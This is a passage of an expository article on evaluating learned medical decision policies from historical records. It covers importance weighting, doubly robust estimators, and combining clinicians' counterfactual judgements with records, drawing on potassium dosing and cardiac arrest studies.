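# Using human judgements of counterfactual behaviour to evaluate AI policies before deployment: bias, noise and missing labels

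## Why ask people what would have happened under a policy nobody has run?

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well a new way of making decisions would work, using records of decisions made in another way. Hospitals, schools and web companies can use it to avoid testing a bad rule on real patients, pupils or customers, which can be harmful or expensive. These methods are all limited because the records contain results only for the actions people took, while a new rule is usually interesting because it would choose some of the actions they didn't take. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, proposed asking people who know the field what would have happened if those actions had been taken, and combining their answers with the records.

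### A dosing rule and a pile of old records

The motivating example in *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is a hospital that gives intravenous potassium to patients whose blood potassium is low. Too little or too much potassium can stop the heart. The hospital has years of records from its present protocol and a proposal for a new dosing rule, and it wants to know whether the new rule is better before using it to dose any patient.

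Each record has three parts. The situation, $s$, is what the staff knew about the patient: laboratory results, vital signs, other drugs and age. The action, $a$, is the dose, say 0, 10, 20 or 40 milliequivalents (mEq, the usual unit for electrolytes). The reward, $r$, is a number that scores the outcome. Mandyam and colleagues set it to 1 if the patient's potassium is in the normal range two hours after the dose and 0 if it is not. *APRIL*, a later paper on the same task by Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025), uses a score that falls gradually outside the range, so a reading half a unit too high still gets about 0.98. The choice matters because two quite different dosing rules can score nearly the same under the gradual version.

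A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. The behaviour policy, $\pi_b$, is the one in force when the staff made the records, and the target policy, $\pi_e$, is the proposed one. The value of the target policy, $v(\pi_e)$, is the average reward it would earn if the hospital used it on the same kind of patients. With the yes-or-no score, this value is the share of patients who would end up in range.

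If the hospital had tried every dose on every patient, it could calculate this value from its records, but it has only one outcome per patient. A woman who received 20 mEq and came back into range provides evidence about that dose, but nobody knows what 40 mEq would have done to her. The same gap appears outside medicine. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a website that records whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it displayed, but has no record of how that visitor would have responded to the others.

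The most direct way to evaluate a new policy is to run it and measure the outcomes. That may be practical for a website, but in a hospital it means treating patients on the advice of an untested rule. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* notes that medical work of this kind therefore often relies on a fixed set of historical data. *Guiding Efficient, Effective, and Patient-Oriented Electrolyte Replacement in Critical Care*, for example, describes an existing potassium policy that was learned from one hospital system's records and then applied to records from another database. There it recommended replacing electrolytes less often than the clinicians had, and more often by mouth. This comparison shows how the policy's advice differs from practice, but not whether the patients would have done better under it, which is the question off-policy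 evaluation addresses.

### Three standard estimators

An estimate can go wrong in two ways. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average estimate, if one could repeat the whole exercise on many fresh sets of records. Variance measures how much the estimates scatter around their own average. The root mean squared error, or RMSE, combines the two:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat v-v)^2\big]}=\sqrt{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

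Computing it requires the true value, which a hospital does not have, so researchers use simulators or find a substitute. In their potassium test, Mandyam and colleagues treated clinicians' dosing of patients without kidney disease as the behaviour policy and their dosing of patients with kidney disease, who receive less potassium, as the target policy. They used the average outcome recorded in the second group as the true value. This is a rough approximation, because failing kidneys change how a patient responds to potassium as well as how much a doctor prescribes.

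There are three standard ways to estimate $v(\pi_e)$ from $N$ records.

**Importance weighting** multiplies each recorded reward by how much likelier the target policy is than the behaviour policy to take the recorded action, and averages the results:

$$\hat v_{\text{IS}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_i\,r_i,\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_e(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

**The direct method** fits a reward model $\hat R(s,a)$ to the records and averages its predictions over the actions the target policy would take:

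$$\hat v_{\text{DM}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat R(s_i,\pi_e),\qquad \hat R(s,\pi_e)=\sum_a \pi_e(a\mid s)\,\hat R(s,a).$$

**The doubly robust estimator** starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the importance-weighted error that the model makes on each real record:

$$\hat v_{\text{DR}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat R(s_i,\pi_e)+\rho_i\big(r_i-\hat R(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Dudík and colleagues describe the trade-off between the direct method and importance weighting. The direct method tends towards bias, partly because its reward model is fitted without regard to the target policy. The model is accurate where the old policy acted often, which may be where the new policy seldom acts. Importance weighting needs no reward model, but it needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, and its variance is usually much larger. The doubly robust estimator uses both the reward model and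 the behaviour probabilities, and is unbiased if either is correct. A web company can log the probability with which its software chose each advertisement, but nobody records the probability that a doctor would choose 20 mEq, so in medicine analysts usually have to estimate the behaviour probabilities as well as the reward model.

All of this also assumes that the records include every factor that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so if the records omit how sick they were, treatment looks harmful. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) that no statistical test can confirm that no such factor is missing.

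### When the records barely cover the new policy

Importance weighting requires that, in each situation, the behaviour policy had a positive probability of taking every action that the target policy might take. This condition is called coverage, or common support.

Suppose all patients are alike. The old protocol gave 20 mEq with probability 0.99 and 40 mEq with probability 0.01, and the new rule would give each dose half the time. In truth 20 mEq brings 60% of patients into range and 40 mEq brings 80%, so the new rule is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. A record of 20 mEq has a weight of about 0.5, and a record of 40 mEq has one of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50.

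With 100 records, nearly everything depends on how many patients happened to receive 40 mEq and come into range:

| Patients given 40 mEq who came into range | Chance of this | Approximate estimate (truth: 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0.3 |
| One | 36% | 0.8 |
| Two or more | 19% | 1.3 or higher |

The estimate in the last row is not a possible success rate. The estimates average 0.7 over many sets of records, so the method is unbiased, but it is of little use with a single set because its RMSE is 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Running the new rule on 100 patients would give an RMSE of about 0.05, and matching that would take more than 9,000 of the old records.

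A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i \rho_i)^2/\sum_i \rho_i^2$, which equals the number of records when all weights are equal and shrinks as a few weights become much larger than the rest. If exactly one of the 100 patients received 40 mEq, the effective sample size is about 4.

Real data can be far worse. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated a learned policy for drugs that prevent blood clots on 44,894 stroke patients from a Korean registry. The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, against a customary minimum of 10%. The largest single weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. A weight that large implies that the old policy had less than one chance in 10¹⁴ of giving that patient the treatment they received. No registry could measure so small a probability, so it presumably came from a fitted model of doctors' habits.

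Repeated decisions make the problem worse, because a patient's weight is then the product of the ratios at every step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of ten steps, the weight is 1,024. If the new policy is deterministic, meaning it always recommends exactly one action, a single disagreement with the recorded actions makes the weight zero. Gottesman and colleagues ran into this problem in records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for whom doctors chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. Of 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Even under a policy that always took the doctors' most common choice, only 167 did.

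Those few remaining patients were also unrepresentative. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, against 13 for the whole group. When the researchers used one of the weighted estimators to score a policy of never giving either treatment, it appeared to beat all the others, including the doctors'. The only patients whose care matched that policy throughout were those who had needed neither treatment, and they were already at lower risk.

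A reward model removes some of the error in the estimate. In the potassium example, suppose the model predicts 0.6 for 20 mEq, which is correct, and 0.7 for 40 mEq, which is a little low. The weight of 50 now multiplies the model's error on a record instead of the whole reward, so a success at 40 mEq moves the doubly robust estimate by 50 × 0.3 / 100 = 0.15 instead of 0.5. The RMSE falls from 0.44 to about 0.21, which is still large for a decision about patients.

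### When the records do not cover it at all

Now let the old protocol forbid 40 mEq entirely. Every record is a 20 mEq record with weight 0.5, and the importance-weighted estimate settles at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The half of the new policy that would give 40 mEq contributes nothing, as if the reward of that dose were zero. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the general formula. With $\mathcal U(s)$ the set of actions that the behaviour policy never takes in situation $s$, and $\bar R(s,a)$ the true mean reward,

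$$\text{bias}=-\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_{a\in\mathcal U(s)}\pi_e(a\mid s)\,\bar R(s,a)\Big].$$

Here that is −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4. More records do not help, since none of them will ever contain the missing dose.

Whether an untried action looks good or bad depends on which reward is set to zero. If a patient in range scores 0 and a patient out of range scores −1, which carries the same information as the first scoring, the new rule's estimate becomes 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2. The old rule, at −0.4, now looks worse than the new one, although it looked twice as good under the first scoring. The new rule's estimate would be −0.2 whether 40 mEq cured everybody or nobody. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, in which a bad policy worth −0.7 that chooses untried actions 60% of the time can tie with a good policy worth −0.1, even with unlimited data. If those untried actions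 all earn −1, the estimator leaves out their contribution of −0.6 and values the bad policy at −0.1.

The other two estimators have the same problem. A reward model can estimate the success rate at 40 mEq only by extrapolating. If the records held patients on 10 mEq with a success rate of 0.4 and patients on 20 mEq with 0.6, a straight line through those points would predict 1.0 at 40 mEq, even though too much potassium is dangerous. The doubly robust estimator corrects the reward model using real records of the action in question, so without any records of that dose, its estimate is the same as the reward model's. As Gottesman and colleagues put it, "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried." They sensibly advised researchers to stay with policies close to what doctors already do, but this rules out many of the policies a hospital would most like to know about.

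### What an annotator estimates

Even in a hospital that never gives 40 mEq of potassium, clinicians know something about its likely effect, because they know roughly how much a dose raises blood potassium and which patients clear it slowly. A counterfactual annotation puts that knowledge into a form an estimator can use. It is a person's or model's estimate of the reward that an action not taken would have brought in a recorded situation. In an example from *APRIL*, by Mandyam and colleagues, a patient received 20 mEq, and the annotation is the predicted reward had the dose been 40 mEq. A clinician can also predict the next potassium reading instead of the reward, and a fixed formula can then convert the reading into a reward.

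For one-step decisions, where each choice earns its reward at once and has no effect on later choices, the target of the estimate is $\bar R(s,\tilde a)$, the mean reward of the untaken action $\tilde a$ in situation $s$. (The technical name for this setting is a contextual bandit.) Tang and Wiens call annotations perfect in this setting if they equal that mean on average. Individual answers may miss. Departures from the ideal come in two kinds, which Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, write as

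$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid s,a]=\bar R(s,a)+\varepsilon(s,a),\qquad \text{Var}(g\mid s,a)=\sigma^2(s,a)+\Delta(s,a),$$

where $g$ is the annotation and $\sigma^2$ the variance of real rewards. The annotation bias is $\varepsilon$. If clinicians on average put the success rate of 40 mEq at 0.7 when it is really 0.8, then $\varepsilon=-0.1$. The excess variance is $\Delta$, and it can be negative: real yes-or-no outcomes with a mean of 0.8 have a variance of 0.16, and experienced clinicians who answer with a probability may well scatter less than that.

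*Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) distinguishes "would this patient have done better?" from "will new patients do better?" The first question is about one person, whose known course is evidence about that person's body. The second is about everyone in the same recorded situation. An annotator looking at a chart will naturally answer the first, but policy value depends on the second. The annotator's answers can still be used to estimate policy value if they average out correctly over the patients who share a recorded situation. They may not if the patients who received 20 mEq differed from the rest in some way that the chart omits.

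The annotator's job is harder when there are several decisions in a row, because each annotation must cover all the reward still to come if the staff took the other action now and followed the target policy from then on. Suppose a patient faces six dosing decisions in a day. An annotation at the second decision estimates the total reward over decisions two to six if the staff give 40 mEq at that point and follow the target policy afterwards. In reinforcement learning this is the target policy's Q-function, $Q^{\pi_e}$, so each new target policy needs its own annotations. Tang and Wiens concede that such annotations may be difficult or impossible to get, and that a clinician will more plausibly predict what happens under usual care.

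### Between a retrospective check and a live trial

Tang and Wiens call their approach semi-offline evaluation. A purely retrospective, or offline, check is safe but covers only actions taken under the old policy. A live, or online, trial measures the new policy itself but puts patients at risk. Annotation is a middle option that gives some evidence about untried actions without changing any patient's dose. However, this evidence consists of experts' beliefs, and collecting it takes their time. Tang and Wiens recommend annotation only for a policy that has already passed every check on past data, as a complement to those checks.

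A simpler way for hospitals to use experts is to show them the policy's recommendations and ask whether they look sensible. Gottesman and colleagues recommended such checks when statistical estimates are unreliable, and the checks catch gross errors. In their own work, a learned sepsis policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little sense to a clinician. But the procedure is hard to standardise, and it invites confirmation bias, the habit of finding reasons for a conclusion one has already been given. A doctor who sees that the computer recommends "40 mEq" can usually think of a justification. A doctor who disagrees with the recommendation may also be wrong, and a judgement of "sensible" can't be converted into an estimate of the policy's value.

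An annotator can work without seeing the policy. The hospital asks what 0, 10 and 40 mEq would each have done for a patient who received 20, without saying which dose the new rule prefers. Tang and Wiens expect this to reduce confirmation bias, though they do not rule it out. The protection is strongest for one-step decisions. Over several steps, the annotator has to predict what would happen if staff kept following the new rule, which seems hard to do without knowing the rule.

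## How accurate are people's judgements of what would have happened?

Counterfactual annotations are hard to check because the patient never received the other treatment. Some of the most detailed evidence on how well experts make these judgements concerns patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Doctors often have to decide whether to continue life support before anyone can know whether the patient will wake, and if they stop it, nobody can find out whether the patient would have woken.

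### Would these patients have woken?

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 adults at one American centre who were unresponsive after doctors had restarted their hearts. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 became brain-dead or were still unresponsive when they left. It is unknown whether the remaining 1,431 could have recovered. Doctors withdrew life support from 867 of them because the brain seemed unlikely to recover. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers counted them as unknown because their doctors may also have limited treatment, for example by not offering dialysis.

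For these 1,431 patients, the untaken action is full life support, and the reward is 1 if the patient wakes and survives to discharge and 0 otherwise. Most research on cardiac arrest has assumed that the reward would have been 0 for all of them, which puts the rate of good outcomes in the whole group at 26%. If all of them would have recovered, the rate would be 86%. Elmer and colleagues consulted experts to narrow this range.

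Thirty-eight specialists from several countries made the estimates. They met by video in groups of three or four and saw a summary of each case, along with the original brain scans and recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They could also question a presenter who had the full medical record. Each expert then independently estimated the probability that the patient would have woken and survived to discharge if life support had continued. The scale had seven points: 0, up to 1%, 1–5%, 5–10%, 10–25%, 25–50% and above 50%. The panel produced 4,381 estimates in 1,032 hours of expert time, about 14 minutes per estimate.

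At least half of the estimates were 1% or lower, but the experts often disagreed about individual patients:

| Threshold | All experts below it | All experts at or above it | Experts on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.2% of patients | 15.9% | 47.9% |
| 5% | 69.0% | 4.9% | 26.1% |
| 10% | 85.8% | 1.3% | 12.9% |

How much this disagreement matters depends on how the answers are used. Medical professionals in an earlier survey identified 1% as a clinically important threshold, so experts who answer 0.5% and 4% might give a family opposite advice. An estimate of policy value depends on the difference in percentage points, which is often small here but can add up over many patients. If the hospital had continued life support for all 1,431 patients, an average recovery probability of 1% would mean about 14 more survivors, and 5% would mean about 72.

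### Testing the experts on known outcomes

The researchers also mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts how these cases ended or that they were different. The median rating was the highest on the scale, above 50%, and the lowest was 25–50%. So the experts did not treat any of these patients as hopeless.

This test was probably easier than the real task. The information shown for these patients went up to hospital discharge, so it may have included signs that they were waking. The researchers also included no hidden cases with a known poor outcome, so the test can't show how often experts see a chance of recovery in patients who have none.

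The 30 recoveries are also too few to show whether the low estimates are right. Estimates of 1% are well calibrated if about one in every 100 patients who receive them recovers. To check this, researchers would need hundreds of patients who received that estimate and stayed on life support. Even if the estimate were right, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 such patients would recover. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reliably assess the experts' calibration for most of the cases.

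Experts also judged 34 cases a second time, at least a year later. The median change was zero points on the scale, and at least three quarters of the answers moved by no more than one point. Individual experts were therefore fairly consistent, but this doesn't show that their judgements were accurate.

Doctors normally learn to make better predictions by finding out what happens to their patients. But if they withdraw life support from a patient who seems hopeless, the patient dies and the death appears to confirm the prediction. A specialist could treat hundreds of patients this way without learning which predictions were too pessimistic. Doctors also made some of these decisions before late recoveries would have become visible. A quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake, while half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons came within 76 hours of the arrest.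 The patients who recovered were less severely ill to begin with, so these figures don't show that the others would have woken.

### Why agreement with experts is not accuracy

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same registry and expert ratings to compare models that predict recovery. The data included 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 with only the experts' estimates.

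Where outcomes were known, the researchers scored the model's predictions with two common measures, AUROC and the Brier score. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who recovered above a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average and perfect ranking scores 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. For patients whose outcomes were unknown, the researchers measured the average distance between the model's probability and the mean of the experts' probabilities.

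| Model | AUROC (known outcomes) | Brier score (known outcomes) | Distance from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network moderately fitted to experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network strongly fitted to experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |
| Decision trees trained on known outcomes and experts' averages | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
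| Decision trees trained as if no unknown patient could recover | 0.873 | 0.193 | 0.140 |

The three neural networks are almost equally good at ranking patients, but their probabilities are very different. AUROC doesn't measure this difference because it depends only on the order of the predictions. If a model halved every probability, its AUROC would stay the same, although a patient with a 60% chance would now appear to have a 30% chance.

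The strongly fitted network agrees closely with the experts but predicts poorly for patients whose outcomes are known. About 68% of those patients recovered, so a model that predicted 68% for everyone would get a Brier score of about 0.22. The network's score of 0.407 is nearly twice as bad. Part of the reason is that Shen and colleagues, besides rewarding agreement with the experts, counted every known poor outcome 32 times in training. In a group where 68% of patients recover, that weighting alone would push the predicted probability of recovery down to about 6%, with little effect on how patients are ranked.

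A model's predictions can also be close to the experts' ratings without using those ratings in training. The last model in the table was trained on data that treated every patient with an unknown outcome as certain not to have recovered. Its predictions were still closer to the experts' ratings than those of the model trained on their average ratings. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern with two other types of model. Most expert ratings were near zero, so a model that gives nearly everyone a low probability will agree with them fairly well.

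The experts may still be right about the patients they rated. Those patients were much sicker than the ones who recovered. Of the rated patients, 67% were in the most severe category of coma, compared with 9% of those with a good outcome, so a model trained only on known outcomes may be far too optimistic about them. If the experts are right, the first network overstates these patients' chances by roughly 40 percentage points on average. But the experts may all be too pessimistic, in which case the strongly fitted network reproduces their error. We can't tell from the data which is true, because the distance from expert opinion measures only agreement.

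### Different labels from the same answers

An analyst who has the experts' answers still has to decide how to turn them into numbers. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, tried ten ways of handling patients who died after withdrawal, using ratings from the same panel. The ten resulting models ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.921 and 0.927, but disagreed widely about the patients with unknown outcomes.

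When the researchers labelled all of these patients as unable to recover, the model gave 52.0% of them a 1% or lower chance of recovery. The figure was 30.1% when they left these patients out of the training data. The choice of method mattered just as much when they used the experts' answers. The figure was 0.6% if they took the most optimistic of the three answers for each patient, 6.7% if they used all three answers separately, and 43.9% if they kept only the patients whom all three experts had put at 1% or below. This last method leaves only pessimistic expert labels in the training data, although relying on agreement sounds cautious.

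For 19.6% of the patients, at least one model gave a chance of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%. The models also ranked patients differently, so some models giving higher chances overall doesn't fully explain the disagreement. For one patient, one model gave a chance above 70% and another gave less than 5%. For a different patient, the second of these models gave the higher chance.

An evaluator who uses expert ratings as annotations faces similar choices. Suppose three experts choose "up to 1%", "1–5%" and "5–10%" for the same patient. Using the top of each range, as both research teams did, gives an average estimated reward of 5.3%, while using the bottom gives 2.0%. This choice made little difference to how Shen and colleagues' models compared with each other, but it matters more if the annotation is used directly to estimate a policy's value.

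### Knowing how the case ended

The cardiac arrest experts knew that the patients in the main review had died. This could produce hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, tested whether knowing how a case ended changed doctors' estimates of how likely a bad outcome had been. The 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, read the same four cases with a good ending, a bad ending or no ending, assigned at random. For a patient with abdominal pain, the average estimate was 14.9% with no ending and 32.4% with a bad one. The estimate rose from 32.1% to 43.5% in a trauma case and from 49.2% to 62.2% in a chest pain case. There was no clear effect in a headache case. The researchers suggest that bad outcomes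 are so rare in such a case that the doctors recognised the low risk whichever ending they read.

Some change would be reasonable, because each outcome gives a little evidence of how dangerous such cases are. But a doctor whose estimate rises from 14.9% to 32.4% after one bad outcome is giving everything they knew before only as much weight as the outcomes of about four patients.

These doctors were judging the treatment that the patient had received, while an annotator judges a different one, so the effect may differ in size, and its direction isn't obvious either. A clinician who knows that 20 mEq of potassium failed to bring a patient into range might conclude too readily that 40 mEq would have worked. Knowing that patients had died could have made the cardiac arrest panel's estimates too low, but the experts also knew when doctors had stopped treatment, so they had good reason to discount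 the death in those cases. Elmer and colleagues had no comparison group that rated the same patients without knowing what happened, so the effect on their results is unknown.

Outcome bias is a related problem in which people judge the quality of a decision by its result. In a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey, repeated in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, participants read about a heart operation that kills 8% of patients, and learn either that it succeeded or that it failed. Judging the decision to operate by its result would be a mistake, because the risk was 8% in both versions and the decision was therefore equally good.

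Doctors also make this mistake. In the abdominal pain case, 84% of Plaum and colleagues' participants called the care adequate when they read no ending, but only 44% did when it ended badly. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors to mark trainee doctors' diagnostic reasoning out of 10, with a pass mark of 6. The same reasoning received an average mark of 6.26 when the patient recovered, but a failing 5.25 when the patient came to harm.

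This could affect annotators who treat a question about another dose as a question about whether their colleague made a mistake. Some evidence suggests that outcomes affect people's beliefs about alternatives less than their views about blame. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) asked 212 members of the public, health workers and safety experts about hospital incidents with different outcomes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 after little or no harm to 3.25 after a death. The average rating of how avoidable the incident was, which is closer to a counterfactual judgement, hardly changed, from 4.02 to 3.98. But people rated all the incidents as highly avoidable, which left little room for an increase. Plaum and colleagues' results are more worrying because the outcome changed doctors' probability estimates.

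### Misjudging what treatments do

Annotators can also be wrong because they misjudge how well a treatment works, even when they don't know the outcome. In *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave 542 American primary care clinicians four cases of the kind they see regularly. The table compares the clinicians' median answers with the best evidence the researchers could find.

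| Treatment and the event it should prevent | Risk without treatment: clinicians | Risk without treatment: evidence | Chance that treatment prevents it: clinicians | Chance that treatment prevents it: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, stroke | 5% | 0.4–2% | 50% | 0.2–1% |
| Blood-pressure drugs, cardiovascular event | 10% | 3–12% | 30% | 0–3.3% |
| Bisphosphonates, hip fracture | 10% | 0.3–1% | 40% | 0.1–0.4% |
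| Statins, cardiovascular event | 10% | 2–5% | 20% | 0.3–2% |

A drug can't prevent more strokes than would have happened without it, yet 70% of the clinicians estimated a higher chance of warfarin preventing a stroke than of the patient having one.

Many of the clinicians were probably thinking of relative risk. Warfarin reduces the risk of stroke by 39–50% of what it was before. If the risk is 2%, halving it prevents one stroke per 100 patients, so the benefit to each patient is 1 percentage point, not 50. This explains only some of the errors, because between 38% and 54% of the answers in each case were higher than even the relative figure. The clinicians did better on an abstract problem that gave them both the risk and the relative reduction. The correct answer was one patient in 100, and the median response was two.

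The errors in the last two columns might therefore shrink if annotators predicted the outcome under each treatment separately instead of working out the difference, but the errors in the untreated risks would remain. If the reward for avoiding a hip fracture is 1, the average reward without treatment is 0.99 or higher according to the evidence, but a clinician who gives the median answer would estimate 0.90. If the average answer were also 0.90, the annotation bias would be about −0.09, and a policy that treats more people could look better than it is.

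Experience doesn't seem to solve this problem. Morgan and colleagues found no significant difference between trainees and practising clinicians. Plaum and colleagues found that years of experience had no effect on how doctors rated the quality of care.

An analyst also can't correct the annotations by assuming that doctors always err in the same direction. An earlier review found that clinicians tend to overestimate the benefits of treatments and underestimate the harms, but the British family doctors surveyed in *GPs’ understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions* overestimated both. The researchers suggest that family doctors see more side effects because they follow patients for longer.

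### What disagreement between experts means

Uncertainty about the outcome can make experts disagree, but this depends on whether they are asked for yes-or-no answers or probabilities. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain set of test results would wake. If experts have to answer yes or no, they may well split even if they all know the 30% figure. If they give probabilities, they should all answer 30%, and the excess variance would be negative.

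The experts on the cardiac arrest panel all saw the same material before giving their probabilities. Shen and colleagues argue that disagreement may reflect irreducible uncertainty about an outcome nobody can observe, as well as noise in the experts' answers. They are right that no investigation can reveal what would have happened to a patient who has died. But if one expert answers 0 and another answers 10%, at least one of them has misjudged the share of similar patients who would recover, even if nobody can tell which.

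Experts in Elmer and colleagues' study tended to repeat their own answers a year later, so their disagreement does not look like carelessness. Three experts departed from the median unusually often, but removing them made no significant difference to the results, so a few eccentric raters don't explain the disagreement either. Experts who worked at the hospital where the patients had been treated gave slightly lower estimates than outsiders, which could reflect local habits or greater uncertainty among the outsiders. Confidence was little help in finding the mistakes, because although it was lower when the experts disagreed, the median answer was still "very confident".

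The stable differences also make the average harder to interpret. If two experts say 0% and a third says 25%, the average is about 8%, which none of them believes. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that such an average may be meaningless if the experts have fundamentally different views of the problem. In policy evaluation, the average does have a clear meaning as an estimate of the average reward, but it is accurate only if the experts' errors roughly cancel out.

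Sometimes people don't have enough evidence to give a good answer. *Estimating the percentage of patients who might benefit from proton beam therapy* reports a survey that asked specialists what percentage of patients would do better with proton beams than with ordinary X-ray radiotherapy. Of those asked, 41% declined to fill in the form because they felt there were too few data on outcomes for many tumour types and age groups. The median answer was 15%, with a very wide range.

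After discussion at two meetings, which added no data on how patients fared, the group agreed on 13%. The researchers thought even this was probably too high, perhaps by a large margin, because many of the discussions consisted of enthusiasts persuading slightly more optimistic ones.

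## How can the judgements be combined with recorded data?

If a hospital adds each annotation to its records as though it described another patient, and then applies importance weighting as usual, it can get a wrong answer even if every annotation is exactly right. In slides about their paper, Tang and Wiens call this approach "not theoretically valid".

### Why annotations are not extra patients

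Tang and Wiens demonstrate the problem with a small example. There are two equally common situations and two actions, up and down. The reward is 1 in situation 1 and 0 in situation 2, regardless of the action, so every policy is worth 1/2. The old policy always chose up, and the data consist of one record from each situation. An annotator adds, correctly, that choosing down in situation 1 would also have earned 1.

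The new policy goes down in situation 1 and up in situation 2. The two records alone give an estimate of 0, because the new policy would never take the action in the only record with a reward. Adding the annotation as a third record gives this:

| Entry | Reward | Old policy's probability, from the pooled data | New policy's probability | Weight | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1, up (record) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
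| Situation 1, down (annotation) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Situation 2, up (record) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 2/3, but the true value is 1/2. The two entries for situation 1 correctly average 1, and the entry for situation 2 is also correct, but situation 1 now makes up two thirds of the data instead of half. Importance weights correct for how often each action appears within a situation, but not for how often the situation itself appears.

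More data won't fix this. If $d(s)$ is the true share of situation $s$, $V(s)$ the new policy's average reward there, and $k(s)$ the average number of annotations per record, then the pooled estimate settles at

$$\frac{\sum_s d(s)\,[1+k(s)]\,V(s)}{\sum_s d(s)\,[1+k(s)]}.$$

A hospital could easily run into this problem, because it would probably spend its experts' time on the difficult cases. Suppose half of its patients are mildly ill and half are severely ill, and the new rule would bring 90% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe cases into range. The rule's true value is 0.7. If experts annotate three other doses for every severe case and none for the mild ones, severe cases outnumber mild ones by four to one in the pooled data, and the estimate falls to 0.58. Mandyam and colleagues point out that the doubly robust estimator has the same problem, and that the resulting bias can be arbitrarily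 large.

Pooling is harmless for one-step decisions if every record has the same number of annotations, because the factor $1+k(s)$ in the formula then cancels and each situation keeps its true share. Equal numbers are not enough when decisions have several steps, because the annotations also change how common the later situations are.

Tang and Wiens tested pooling on simulated one-step problems with 1,000 records each. In one problem, the average reward was 1 or 2 in the first situation, depending on the action, and 1 in the second. The old policy always took the worse action in the first situation, and the new policy always took the better one. Only the first situation had annotations. The standard deviations they report match those of a single record, so the RMSE in the last column of the table is calculated for the average of all 1,000 records.

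| Method | Bias | Standard deviation, one record | RMSE, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | −1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Annotations added as records | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.17 |
| Tang and Wiens's method, equal weights | 0 | 0.7 | 0.02 |

Pooling is still better than ignoring the annotations here, because the records contain nothing about the better action. Pooling looks worse when the old policy took each action half the time, because the records alone then give an unbiased estimate and pooling introduces a bias of 0.2.

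### Splitting each record's weight

Tang and Wiens's solution is to give each record a total weight of one, however many annotations it has, and to divide that weight between the real outcome and the annotations. The resulting reweighting estimator, which they call C-IS and Mandyam and colleagues call IS⁺, takes three steps.

First, the analyst gives each record non-negative weights, one for each action, that add up to 1. The weight $w^a$ applies to the outcome of the action the staff took, and $w^{\tilde a}$ applies to the annotation for another action $\tilde a$. A missing annotation gets a weight of zero.

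The second step is to work out how often information about each action now appears in each situation. Let $\bar W(a\mid s,\check a)$ be the average weight on action $a$ among records in which the staff took action $\check a$ in situation $s$. The augmented behaviour policy is

$$\pi_b^+(a\mid s)=\sum_{\check a}\bar W(a\mid s,\check a)\,\pi_b(\check a\mid s).$$

This is the policy that would have produced the same mix of actions if every annotation had been a real outcome, though no doctor ever followed it.

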